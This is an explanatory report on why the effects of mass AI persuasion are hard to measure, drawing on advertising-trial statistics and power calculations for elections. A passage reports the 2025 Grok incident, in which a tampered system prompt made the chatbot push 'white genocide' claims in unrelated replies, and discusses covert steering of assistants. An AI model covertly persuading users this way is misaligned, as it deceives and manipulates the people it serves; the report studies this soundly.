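# Measuring the effects of mass AI-generated persuasion: why it may be nearly impossible, and what evidence policy should require

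## What has to be measured, and why it is disputed

Mass AI persuasion is the use of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Campaigns, charities, companies and governments have long tried to change minds, but generative AI makes this cheaper and lets one operator hold separate conversations with many thousands of people at once. Regulators deciding what to restrict, and the evaluators who test AI models for them, need measurements that show whether AI persuasion moves public opinion or elections by an amount that matters.

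### Advertisements, open argument and hidden instructions

Advertisements are the most visible form of AI-generated persuasion. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of the state's Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, as Axios reported in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). A deepfake is a video that shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. The Wesleyan Media Project, in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), had identified 33 AI advertisements by May 2026, at a cost of about $20 million, and 164 by early September, at just under $80 million. After the November midterms, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cited a spending total more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle.

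These counts are probably too low. The Wesleyan researchers identify AI advertisements from disclaimers, news reports and their coders' own judgment, and 69% of those they had found by September carried no disclaimer. Outside paid advertising, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber ran detection software on the websites, emails and social media posts of 12,977 US candidates for *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026). They found that generated content rose between 2023 and 2025 and that campaigns often did not disclose it. All these figures measure spending and volume, not whether the content changed anyone's mind.

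A chatbot can also argue a case openly, in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm ask people by text to give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to talk with voters in this way.

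The hardest form to notice is an everyday assistant whose operator has secretly instructed it to favour a view. A crude example came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began inserting remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (Axios, 2025) described two users who got commentary on South Africa, one after asking where a photograph of a grassy landscape came from and the other after asking Grok to check a baseball player's salary. A South African court had found in February that the claims of a white genocide were untrue.

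The replies did not all favor the claim equally. Axios quoted one saying that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted". Another, which only called the claim "highly controversial", went to Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who had sent Grok a picture from a dog show and asked whether it was true. Grok's output normally varies, but Golbeck noticed that it kept making nearly identical points and concluded that someone had written the answer in, according to The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa's racial politics?* (2025).

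xAI's own account came close to that. An employee had altered the chatbot so that it would give "a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's explanation in The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa…* (2025). Whoever did it had got round the company's review process for changes to the prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user writes to it, Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed the change and afterwards published Grok's prompts, a step that the Future of Life Institute recorded in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Some users had asked Grok itself for an explanation, but chatbots invent things, and its answers are poor evidence.

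People noticed what Grok was doing because it raised the subject everywhere. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) points out that an operator could be far more discreet, stressing some sources or arguments over others so that users notice nothing. Covert persuasion means arguing for a position without disclosing the intention to persuade.

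### Persuasion and manipulation

Because covert persuasion sounds like manipulation, the two terms need separate definitions. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation skips that process by deceiving them. By this definition, the Ossoff deepfake manipulates any viewer who believes the footage is real. A chatbot that lists facts about a charity is persuading its readers if the facts are true and manipulating them if it made the facts up.

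Hidden instructions are a harder case. Someone who talks to a secretly steered assistant can inspect every argument it gives, and the arguments may even be good, but they cannot inspect the selection because they do not know that anyone made one. Whether this is deception probably depends on what users are entitled to assume about an assistant, and the answer is not obvious from Simon's definition.

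A five-point shift in a survey looks the same whether true facts or a lie produced it, so the size of an effect cannot show that anyone did wrong. A campaign can also lie flagrantly without changing anyone's mind.

### Three quantities

Public debate conflates three quantities that can differ enormously in size. Persuasiveness is how much a model changes the opinions of the people listening to it. The population effect is the average change in opinion among everyone the model could reach, including people who never interact with it. A change of result means that an election or policy decision came out differently than it would have without the model.

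A hypothetical town of 100,000 voters is about to hold a referendum on building a tram line. A chatbot argues for the tram, and support rises by 10 percentage points among people who discuss it with the chatbot. But most people use the chatbot for things like recipes and homework, and only 1% of voters, or 1,000 people, ever bring up the tram. The tram therefore gains 100 supporters, which raises support across the town by 0.1 percentage points. If it would have lost by 54,000 votes to 46,000, it still loses, by 53,900 to 46,100.

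If the town had been split 50,050 against and 49,950 in favour, the same 100 converts would have changed the result, and the tram would have been built. Whether the result changes therefore depends as much on how close the vote is as on the chatbot, and a tiny effect on the population can still do harm.

Multiplying persuasiveness by the share of people who listen, as the tram example does, gives at best a first guess at the population effect with real people. Velez and colleagues note that users who bring up politics are probably those who follow it most closely, and that such people are usually the hardest to persuade, which would make the estimate too high. They also note that a familiar assistant returning to a subject over many weeks might persuade more than a single conversation with an unfamiliar one, which would make the estimate too low.

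Claims that AI-generated persuasion changed an election result are the boldest and usually have the least evidence. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who named a deepfake advertisement as one of the reasons he lost. He may have been right, but to know, one would have to rerun the election with the same rivals and voters and without the deepfake.

### Comparison and chance

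Every statement about the effect of persuasion contains such a comparison. The treatment effect of a message is the difference between the outcome with the message and the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person or the same town, so researchers have to find a stand-in for the missing one.

Simple comparisons are an unreliable way to measure the chatbot's effect. If support for the tram rises by three points in the month after the chatbot appears, the cause may be a rise in petrol prices that month. People who talked to the chatbot about the tram may like it better than their neighbours do, but they may have raised the subject because they already liked trams. Researchers call this second problem selection bias.

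Random assignment deals with both problems. A researcher recruits 2,000 voters, and a computer randomly assigns 1,000 to discuss the tram with the chatbot and 1,000 to discuss an unrelated topic with it. (In Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments, the comparison group chatted about a neutral, non-political topic.) Since only chance separates the groups, they start out alike on average in age, petrol bills and support for the tram, and they are exposed to the same news. If 56% of the tram group and 46% of the other group then favour the tram, the estimated effect is 10 points. As far as anyone outside xAI knows, Grok's replies of May 2025 had no such comparison group, which is one reason nobody can estimate their effect on opinion.

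The 10 points are an estimate because a random split is never perfectly even. How uneven it tends to be depends first on how widely individuals differ, measured by the standard deviation (SD). On a yes-or-no question in an evenly divided town, the SD is 50 percentage points, the maximum. Velez and colleagues used a five-point scale of support for a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, and their figures imply an SD of about 1.4 points. Researchers often state effects as fractions of an SD so they can compare studies that used different scales. An effect of 0.1 SD on the basic income scale is about a seventh of one point.

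The number of people matters too. The standard error (SE) is how far an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the same study with new participants. For two groups of *n* people each it is roughly

SE = SD × √(2/*n*)

which for the tram study gives 50 × √(2/1,000), or 2.2 percentage points. The square root makes precision expensive, since halving the standard error takes four times as many people. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 5.6 to 14.4 points. It is the range of effects that the data do not rule out; if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true effect.

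Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In a common version of the test, a study detects an effect when its estimate is so far above zero that chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the true effect is 10 points, the study of 2,000 voters has a power of nearly 100%.

The researcher next tries to measure the population effect. She gives a random half of the town access to the chatbot and withholds it from the other half. Every voter takes part, 50,000 on each side, and the standard error falls to 0.32 of a point. But only 1% of those with access will ever mention the tram to the chatbot, so the true difference between the halves is 0.1 of a point, a third of the standard error. The study's power is about 9%, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive if the chatbot had no effect. Although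 this study has fifty times as many participants as the small one, it will most likely fail to detect any effect from the chatbot that did so well there.

Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. In a field experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot inserted arguments about basic income into some participants' everyday chats for eight weeks. The researchers then treated one survey answer as a vote for or against a monthly payment. They estimated a shift of 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.36 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The interval includes zero, so they detected no effect on this measure. But it also includes a shift of 3.7 points, which would turn a 53–47 defeat into a victory. If the true shift were exactly 1 point, a study with this standard error would detect it only about 18% of the time. On a finer scale built from three questions,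 the same participants did show a small shift, which the yes-or-no coding failed to detect.

Anyone arguing that a form of persuasion is harmless thus needs an interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter, not just one that includes zero. Someone also has to specify, preferably before the study starts, how large an effect must be to matter.

### The dispute

Some researchers see a serious threat in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that political contests could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI systems. Others see no sign of such influence in actual elections, and Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, since winning someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Both sides may be relying on data that cannot settle the dispute, because experiments on conversations measure only persuasiveness, and a population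 effect many times the size of the one in the tram town could go undetected in an election result.

Little research has examined what lies between the two. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harm that generative AI might do to the information people rely on. Just over a third expressed the fear that it would undermine democratic decisions. Nine claimed to measure any impact, all of them one-off laboratory studies. These mostly measured whether people could tell generated content from human work, how far they trusted their own ability to do so, or how exposure affected their memory, rather than shifts in political opinion. Lai and colleagues thought courts and hospitals were more promising places to begin, because they keep records and have fewer outside influences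 to disentangle. They counted democracy among the systems where it would be hardest to trace a change back to AI.

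## What large advertising trials could and could not detect

Large shops, like courts and hospitals, keep good records, and can look up what many of their customers bought and when. Websites log which visitors they showed an advertisement to, and a computer can choose those visitors at random. An advertiser with all of this has about as good a chance as anyone of measuring mass persuasion in ordinary life.

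Randall Lewis and Justin Rao, economists who did much of the work at Yahoo's research laboratory, examined 25 randomized trials of online display advertisements, the banners and boxes around the content of a web page. The advertisers were large US retailers and financial firms that together spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. The study circulated in 2013 as *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), which contains the figures for each trial and a worked example. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version as *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015).

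Nineteen of the trials measured how much customers of five retailers spent in shops and online. The other six counted new accounts at two financial firms. According to the 2013 version, the campaigns lasted from 2 to 135 days, with a median of 14, and cost between $9,964 and $612,693. Most trials had more than a million participants, including the comparison group.

### A small effect among erratic customers

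Return on investment (ROI) is what a campaign earns beyond its cost, as a percentage of that cost. A campaign that changes nothing has an ROI of −100%, because the advertiser loses everything it spent. One that earns back its cost has an ROI of 0%.

Showing one online advertisement to one person typically costs less than 2 cents, so a campaign can pay for itself by changing what a tiny fraction of people buy. The advertiser therefore has to detect a small effect among customers whose spending is very uneven. Most of them buy nothing from a given shop in a given week, and a few spend a lot. In these trials, the standard deviation of individual spending was typically about ten times the average.

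Two formulas turn this into a forecast of what a trial can detect. Suppose each of two groups has *N* people, the group that sees the advertisement spends *d* dollars more per person than the other, and individual spending has an SD of *s*. The standard error of the difference is *s* × √(2/*N*), as in the tram study. The t-statistic is the difference divided by its standard error:

t = √(*N*/2) × (*d*/*s*)

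If *d* is the true effect, this gives the expected t-statistic. Lewis and Rao look for a value of 3. The tram study used a one-sided 5% test, which an estimate passes if it is at least 1.65 standard errors above zero. A trial with an expected t-statistic of 3 has a power of about 91% in that test.

The other quantity, R², is the share of all the variation in spending that the advertisement accounts for. The overall average lies halfway between the averages of the two groups, so each group is *d*/2 away from it. Squaring that distance and adding it up over everyone gives 2*N* × (*d*/2)². The squared distances of individual customers from their average add up to about 2*N* × *s*². Dividing one by the other leaves

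R² = ¼ × (*d*/*s*)²

Increasing a trial's sample size, *N*, makes an effect easier to detect, but the effect still explains just as little of what people do.

Lewis and Rao built a typical campaign from the medians of the 19 retail trials. It costs $0.14 per person, which buys between 20 and 100 advertisements. Customers spend an average of $7 over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the retailer needs $0.175 of extra gross profit per person, so sales must rise by $0.35 per person, or 5%.

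A 5% rise in sales is hard to detect when it amounts to $0.35 per person and the standard deviation of spending is $75. The effect is only 0.0047 standard deviations, so the advertising explains about five millionths of the variation in spending (R² = 0.0000054). Without random assignment, a difference between the groups too small to notice could easily be larger than the effect. With 2 million people split evenly, the standard error is 10.6 cents and the expected t-statistic is 3.30, so the trial has a 95% chance of detecting the effect. With 200,000 people, the expected t-statistic falls to 1.04, and the trial misses the effect 74% of the time.

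The smaller trial can also mislead the retailer when it detects an effect. Its standard error is 33.5 cents, so an estimate has to exceed about 55 cents to pass the test, but the true effect is 35 cents. Any estimate that passes therefore overstates the effect by more than half, and the retailer would think it had nearly doubled its money.

Even the trial with 2 million people gives an imprecise estimate of profit. If its estimate exactly matched the true return of 25%, the 95% confidence interval would still run from a loss of 49% to a gain of 99%. The advertiser would know that the advertisements had some effect, but not whether to buy more.

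Cheaper persuasion makes profitable effects harder to detect. If the same advertisements had cost 1.4 cents a person, a rise of 3.5 cents would have earned the same 25%, but detecting it would have taken 100 times as many people. A chatbot that delivers a persuasive message for a fraction of a cent could therefore be worth paying for even if its effects were far too small for trials like these to detect.

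### What the 25 trials could settle

In the 2013 version, the median standard error of ROI across the 19 retail trials was 26.1 percentage points. If a trial with that standard error had estimated a return of 20%, its 95% confidence interval would have run from a loss of 31% to a gain of 71%. The standard errors for the financial firms were mostly larger, and including them doubles the median to about 52 points. In the 2015 version, the median confidence interval is over 100 points wide.

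Lewis and Rao then calculated whether each trial could have answered four increasingly demanding questions. The expected t-statistic here is the difference between two possible returns divided by the standard error of ROI. In the median retail trial, that standard error was 26.1 percentage points, so the expected t-statistic for distinguishing a 10% return from breaking even was 10/26.1, or 0.383. Because the t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of people, reaching 3 would take (3/0.383)², or about 61, times as many people.

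| Returns to tell apart | Trials, out of 25, with an expected t-statistic above 3 | Expected t-statistic of the median retail trial | How much larger that trial would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100% (no effect) and 0% | 10 | 3.8 | Large enough already |
| 0% and 50% | 3 | 1.9 | 2.5 times |
| 0% and 10% | 0 | 0.38 | 61 times |
| 0% and 5% | 0 | 0.19 | About 245 times |

Only ten of the 25 trials could reliably detect a change in behaviour large enough to pay for the advertising campaign. Several of those ten could have missed a change half that size.

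Three trials could distinguish an excellent return of 50% from breaking even. None came close to detecting smaller differences, and for the financial firms the median trial would have had to be 1,241 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from zero. Smaller differences matter because a 5% return in two weeks is more than 100% a year, and investors routinely choose between options that differ by much less. But for most of these advertisers, a trial able to detect a 5% return would need more people than live in the United States or cost more than the firm spends on advertising in a year.

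A trial with a huge audience could still give an imprecise answer. The largest campaign, for a financial firm, cost $612,693 and reached nearly 18 million people, about 10,000 of whom opened an account. The standard error on the number of accounts the campaign caused was 288. At $1,000 an account, that is $288,000, or 47 percentage points of ROI. A retailer's two-day campaign, tested on about half a million people, had a standard error of only 9 points. The standard deviation of its customers' spending was less than $10, and the retailer spent 11 cents on each person it reached, compared with 3 cents for the financial firm.

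*Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes a 2007 trial in which Yahoo matched almost 1.6 million of its users to a retailer's customer records and withheld the retailer's advertisements from a random 19% of them. Sales rose by nearly 5% in the group that could see the advertisements, which would have meant a return of almost 100%, but the confidence interval included zero. If the campaign had exactly broken even, the trial would have had a 21% chance of detecting any effect. The researchers reached statistical significance after they added an assumption about how people who saw the advertisements differed from people who did not, the sort of assumption that random assignment is supposed to make unnecessary.

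### The Super Bowl calculation

In the 2013 version, Lewis and Rao answered the objection that the trials might have been too small by imagining an experiment during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season and the largest audience that a US advertiser can buy. A broadcaster would choose at random which of 100 million viewers saw a particular 30-second commercial. Half of them would see it, at a cost of $1 million, or 2 cents each.

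A firm that keeps half of its extra sales as gross profit breaks even if the commercial adds 4 cents of sales per viewer. With 50 million people in each group, the standard error of the estimated effect is the SD of spending divided by 5,000. For an expected t-statistic of 3, the standard error can be at most a third of 4 cents, so the SD can be at most about $67. Since the SD is ten times the average, average spending in the two weeks after the game can be at most $6.67 per person. Over 200 million adults and 26 such periods a year, that limits annual revenue to about $35 billion.

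A firm larger than that could not reliably tell whether its commercial had broken even or done nothing. The commercial costs the same whoever buys it, so the effect needed to pay for it stays at 4 cents. Customers' ordinary spending, and the noise that comes with it, grows with the firm and makes that effect harder to detect.

The smaller the return a firm wants to distinguish from breaking even, the smaller the firm must be. A firm can detect a 50% return if its revenue is at most $17.3 billion, a 10% return if it is at most $3.5 billion, and a 5% return if it is at most $1.7 billion. But Lewis and Rao estimated that a firm devoting 5% of its revenue to advertising needs revenue of about $2.1 billion to afford the commercial. Any such firm that can pay for the commercial is therefore too big to detect a 5% return on it, at least at these profit margins. Lewis and Rao jokingly called this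 result an impossibility theorem. Halving the profit margin would double these revenue limits, because a firm would need twice the extra sales to earn the same profit.

### Which advertisers face this problem

By the same arithmetic, advertising effects are easier to detect for small firms and new products. If hardly anyone buys a product yet, there is little ordinary spending to obscure an effect, so a few cents of extra sales per person are noticeable. Lewis and Rao therefore did not extend their conclusion to small firms, new products, or television commercials that ask viewers to order at once.

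They argued that large advertisers in other industries would find it no easier to measure the effects of their ads than the firms in their trials did. Suppose an American buys a new car every five years and a manufacturer has 15% of the market. The chance that a person buys one of its cars in a given year is then 3%, and the standard deviation of spending over a single month is about 20 times the average. They thought political advertising faced similar difficulties.

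Advertising could still be effective despite these results. The 2007 campaign may well have doubled the retailer's money, and the wide intervals are consistent with both excellent and useless campaigns. *The fruit fly of organizational decision-making*, an essay by a business-school teacher, cites research in which large firms turned out to be wasting money on advertising, but also points to other firms that earned a positive return. It says that marketing staff respond to a disappointing trial by suggesting that customers told their friends, or that the benefit will come years later. Either may be true, and a short trial that compares people who saw an advertisement with people who did not would miss both effects.

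When feedback is this weak, firms can hold wrong beliefs about advertising for a long time. In the 2013 version of their paper, Lewis and Rao compared online stockbrokers with similar businesses and identical gross margins. ETrade spent 12.6% of its revenue on advertising and TD Ameritrade less than 2%. There may have been good reasons for the difference, and they did not consider the comparison conclusive. But if one firm was badly wrong about advertising, it might never have been able to tell from its own sales figures.

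### Ways to get more out of a trial

If researchers know what people bought before a campaign, they can predict part of what those people would have bought anyway and remove it from the comparison. Lewis and Rao reported in 2013 that this reduced the variance of sales (the square of the SD) by up to 40%. But the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the variance. Removing half the variance cuts the standard error by 29%, the same reduction as doubling the number of participants. This helps, but only a little, when a trial needs to be 61 times larger. Cutting the standard error to a tenth would require predicting 99% of the variance.

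In practice the gain can be even smaller. *When Less Is More* describes a later trial with 3 million Yahoo users who were all past customers of one retailer. Using two years of purchase history, along with demographic and other data, improved precision by only 5%. Discarding the half of the sales data that the campaign could not have affected improved it by 31%, as much as increasing the number of users to 5.3 million would have. To identify that half, the researchers showed the comparison group unrelated advertisements, known as control ads, where the retailer's would have appeared, so they could tell who would have seen the campaign and when. The trial found a statistically significant 3.6% rise in sales.

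Control ads used to be expensive because someone had to pay for the space, often to show an advertisement for a charity. With a newer method called "ghost ads", the system records when it would have shown the advertiser's message to someone in the comparison group and shows that person the next advertisement in line. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) reports that this method cut the cost of Google's experiments by an order of magnitude. In the 2013 version of their paper, Lewis and Rao expected free control ads to let advertisers double the size of a trial at no extra cost. Doubling the size would help a firm find out whether its advertisements had any effect, but it would rarely be enough to judge whether they were worth the money.

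An advertiser can also spend more on fewer people. A more expensive campaign has to change behaviour more to pay for itself, so the effect to be detected is larger and easier to find. One retailer spent 11 cents a person in its first trial and 39 cents in its second, and the standard error of ROI fell from 57 points to 15. But such a trial measures the effect of a heavy campaign, which may be more advertising than the firm would ever want to buy. Similarly, if the firm tests only its most responsive customers, or those whose spending is steadiest, the result may not hold for anyone else. An evaluator who recruits people to argue with a chatbot at length gains precision in much the same way, but the result may not apply to ordinary use.

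Advertisements may go on influencing people after a campaign ends, but measuring sales for longer can still make the effect harder to detect. Each extra week adds whatever effect is left, along with a full week of ordinary variation in spending. If weeks are equally noisy and independent, the noise in total spending grows with the square root of the number of weeks. Suppose a campaign raises sales by 5% in the first week, 2% in the second and 1% in the third. Dividing the total effect by the square root of the number of weeks gives 7/√2, or 4.9, after two weeks and 8/√3, or 4.6, after three, so including the third week makes the effect harder to detect.

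Lewis and colleagues show that, as a rule of thumb, another week of data helps detect an effect only if that week's effect is more than half the average of the weeks before. A trial that stops early may therefore have the best chance of detecting an effect but still miss much of its total size. Choosing the best period requires knowing how fast the effect fades, which is part of what the trial is supposed to find out. The researchers chose periods of one to four weeks and admitted that this was a judgment call.

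Pooling the results of many campaigns is more promising. In 2013 Lewis and Rao thought that some firms could learn the average effect of their advertising from repeated trials costing $500,000 each, but doubted that this would help much with any single campaign. Each trial's signal is so weak that a sensible analyst who combined it with the average from earlier trials would barely change her beliefs. Firms also keep changing their advertisements, and the more these differ in effect, the less the average helps predict how well the next one will work.

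### Whether measurement has improved

A decade later, online platforms had run enough trials to test the limits of pooling. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, treated each campaign on Meta's platforms as one data point. They trained a model to relate a campaign's measured effect to data that a platform records anyway, such as the budget, the audience, the share of people who saw the advertisements, and purchases that followed a click. Without a comparison group, the model then predicted the effects of campaigns. They measured effects in extra conversions per dollar, where a conversion is any action an advertiser wants to count, from viewing a page to buying something.

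The model's predictions accounted for 88% of the variation between campaigns. The industry's usual shortcut, which credits an advertisement with any conversion within seven days of a click, accounted for 19%. When used to judge whether a campaign had succeeded, the model gave a different answer from the randomized trials in 8–12% of cases, and the shortcut did so in 12–20%.

This improves substantially on what Lewis and Rao expected of pooling, but it depends on having many good trials. Gordon and colleagues had 2,226 measured effects from 998 experiments. When trained on only 50, the model explained 37% of the variation. When trained on the full set, it explained 72% for advertisers not in the training data, but the share fell by about 21 percentage points when it predicted results from a different year. The data, from late 2019 and early 2020, covered only trials with at least a million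 people in the group eligible to see the advertisements, and half had more than 7.4 million users in all. Applying the method to AI persuasion would first require hundreds of field trials of it. And since conversions are not profits, the predictions alone cannot show whether a campaign was worth its cost.

Trials have also become much cheaper to start. According to Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025), a test that might once have required more than $100,000 of advertising now requires $5,000, and tests give conclusive results up to 50% more often. EMARKETER's *FAQ on incrementality* attributes the lower minimum to Bayesian statistical models. These models start with an estimate of how advertisements are likely to perform, update it with the trial's results, and report a probability.

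In Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, $5,000 would reach about 36,000 people. With a comparison group of the same size, a true return of 25% gives an expected t-statistic of 0.62 and a power of about 15%. In a trial of this size, even a Bayesian model's result will depend largely on its starting estimate, unless the outcome is far less noisy than those customers' spending or the effect is far larger.

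Some of the improvement may instead reflect a lower standard of proof. Google now plans to let advertisers choose the confidence level at which they see results. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that Meta compares campaigns by drawing 10,000 times from the range of effects that the data make plausible and counting how often each campaign has the lowest cost per result. A campaign that wins 7,000 of the draws has roughly a 70% chance of being the better buy. A shop deciding where to spend its next $5,000 can reasonably act on that, since it will not lose much if it is wrong.

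Privacy protection pulls in the other direction. Some advertising systems add random noise to the totals they report so that nobody can work out what an individual user did. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) derives what this does to the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect. If the noise added to each group's total has an SD of *q*, the standard error of the difference between the groups becomes

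SE = √(2*s*²/*N* + 2*q*²/*N*²)

The privacy term shrinks faster than the other term as *N* grows. The added noise therefore barely affects a trial with millions of users, but it can matter a great deal for a small trial or a small subgroup within a large one. It most affects the small advertisers that the $5,000 minimum was supposed to bring in.

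## How large a trial of AI persuasion would have to be

An evaluator who is planning a trial of AI persuasion can run the arithmetic of Lewis and Rao in reverse. They knew how many people were in each trial and calculated its expected t-statistic. She sets the expected t-statistic at 3, which gives a power of about 91%, and solves for the number of people:

*N* = 18 × (*s*/*d*)²

As before, *N* is the number of people in each group, *d* the average effect and *s* the standard deviation of the outcome. The 18 is 2 × 3², where 3 is the expected t-statistic. Many researchers settle for 80% power in a two-sided test, which can detect effects in either direction. That requires an expected t-statistic of only 2.8 (Gelman and Carlin, 2014, *Beyond Power Calculations*), which lowers the 18 to about 16.

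On a yes-or-no vote in an evenly divided electorate, *s* is 50 percentage points.

| Average effect on the vote | The same effect in SDs | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.2 | 450 |
| 1 point | 0.02 | 45,000 |
| 0.1 of a point | 0.002 | 4.5 million |
| 0.05 of a point | 0.001 | 18 million |

The rule also applies when the goal is to rule out an effect. If a chatbot has no effect at all, a trial of this size has the same 91% chance of ruling out an effect as large as *d*. A regulator therefore needs 45,000 people in each group either to detect a one-point effect on votes or to rule one out.

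Experiments on AI persuasion usually look for effects near the top of the table. DiGiuseppe and Robison planned for 500 people per group in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) to detect a difference of 0.15 SD, about a quarter of the chatbot's persuasive effect in a pilot study. They said they had "no scientific justification for this number". For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers calculated that 1,500 participants would almost certainly be enough to detect an effect of 0.20 SD. On an evenly divided vote, these effects would be shifts of 7.5 and 10 percentage points. Studies of this size suit questions about what happens in a conversation, but they have almost no chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a point across an electorate.

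### When most people never see the message

As in the tram town, the average effect shrinks when few people meet the persuasive content. If a share *e* of the group is exposed and the content moves those people by *d*, the average over everyone is *e* × *d*. Researchers call this average the intention-to-treat effect, because it includes people who were meant to receive the message and never did. The planning rule becomes

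*N* = 18 × (*s*/(*e* × *d*))²

so the trial grows by 1/*e*². If exposure halves, the trial has to be four times larger.

*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) gives an example in which door-to-door canvassers move the people they talk to by 5 points. If they reach everyone, 3,200 survey responses give 80% power. If they reach one person in five, the average effect falls to 1 point and the study needs 80,000 responses. At $3 per attempted visit and $5 per survey, the cost rises from $20,800 to $520,000.

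Exposure to a chatbot's political arguments may be much rarer. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points, but only one user in 200 ever has it. The average effect is then 0.05 points, so the trial needs 18 million people in each group, compared with 450 if everyone had the conversation.

Researchers can avoid much of this penalty if they can tell which members of the comparison group would have been exposed. Broockman and colleagues also sent canvassers to the comparison group, with a placebo conversation about recycling. They could then compare only the people in each group who opened the door. With this design, the trial has to grow by a factor of 1/*e* instead of 1/*e*².

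A chatbot's operator could do something similar with its logs, much as advertising platforms do with ghost ads. It would assign 90,000 users to each group, wait for the 450 or so in each who raise the subject, and survey only those. Dividing the effect on them by 200 would give the average effect on all users. The expected t-statistic would be 3, which would require 18 million people per group without this restriction.

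This shortcut works only if the persuasive instruction does not change who raises the subject. If the chatbot raises the subject unprompted, the operator also has to identify when it would have done so with users in the comparison group. The comparison misses any effect on people who hear the argument second-hand. An outside evaluator can use the method only if the company shares its logs.

### Margins smaller than the error

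Some elections are decided by effects that only the largest of these trials could detect. In November 2026 the Democrat Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st Congressional District by 317 votes after a recount (Nir and Singer 2026, *Morning Digest*). About 325,000 people voted (Inquisitr 2026, *Jake Johnson defeats Brad Finstad, giving Democrats 260 House seats, AP projects*).

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 159 people, or 0.05% of those who voted, could have reversed the result. The hypothetical chatbot that reaches one person in 200 would have persuaded just over 160 to switch.

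No trial within the district could have detected the chatbot's effect. Even if every voter had taken part, half in each group, the standard error would have been 0.18 points, more than three times the effect. Such a trial could reliably detect only shifts of about half a point or more, ten times what it would have taken to elect Finstad. Detecting the effect would take 36 million participants, more than 100 times the number of people who voted.

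Larger electorates with slightly wider margins are more promising. The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*, an unofficial list of US contests with margins of 2% or less, includes the race for Florida's chief financial officer, which was decided by 1.9%, or 152,162 votes. Reversing that result would have taken a shift of 0.93 percentage points. A trial could reliably detect an effect of that size with about 52,000 people in each group, and Florida has enough voters for a trial that large.

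Campaigns face a similar problem when they try to measure what an extra vote costs. Lewis and Rao used figures from David Broockman and Donald Green's study of political advertising to calculate that, if the advertisements had no effect, a trial would need 400,000 people to reliably reject a cost of $50 per vote. That is more than the number who voted in Minnesota's 1st District. Lewis and Rao considered even this coarse test impractical for many candidates.

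As with sales, the test gets harder as persuasion gets cheaper. A campaign that spends 14 cents a person, as in Lewis and Rao's typical retail campaign, has to move the vote by 0.28 percentage points to win votes at $50 each. A trial to test whether it does needs about 574,000 people in each group under the planning rule. If an AI system runs the same campaign for 1 cent a person, it has to move the vote by only 0.02 points, and the trial needs 112.5 million people in each group, or 225 million in total, which is more than have ever voted in a single US election.

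### Asking people beforehand

Sales are a poor guide to opinions in one important respect. What someone buys in a shop this week depends on whether the fridge has broken, but a person who strongly favours a tram line in March will probably still favour it in May. A researcher who asks for people's opinions before the trial can therefore predict most of their later answers and remove that part from the comparison. If the earlier answers explain a share *R*² of the variation in the later ones, the required number of people falls to

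*N* = 18 × (*s*/*d*)² × (1 − *R*²)

Past purchases explained at most 40% of the variance for Lewis and Rao's advertisers. In a canvassing study of attitudes to abortion, Broockman and colleagues found that earlier answers to a single question explained about 25% of the variance. When they combined several questions into an index, earlier answers explained 81%, because combining questions cancels out some of the random error in individual answers. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would take 45,000 people per group without earlier answers, about 34,000 with the single question, and about 8,600 with the index.

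Data that campaigns can buy or look up can't replace asking people about their views. Broockman and colleagues cite a study in which commercial scores and administrative data explained 0.5% of the variation in people's choice of presidential candidate. Adjusting for these data would reduce the number of participants an evaluator needs by one in 200.

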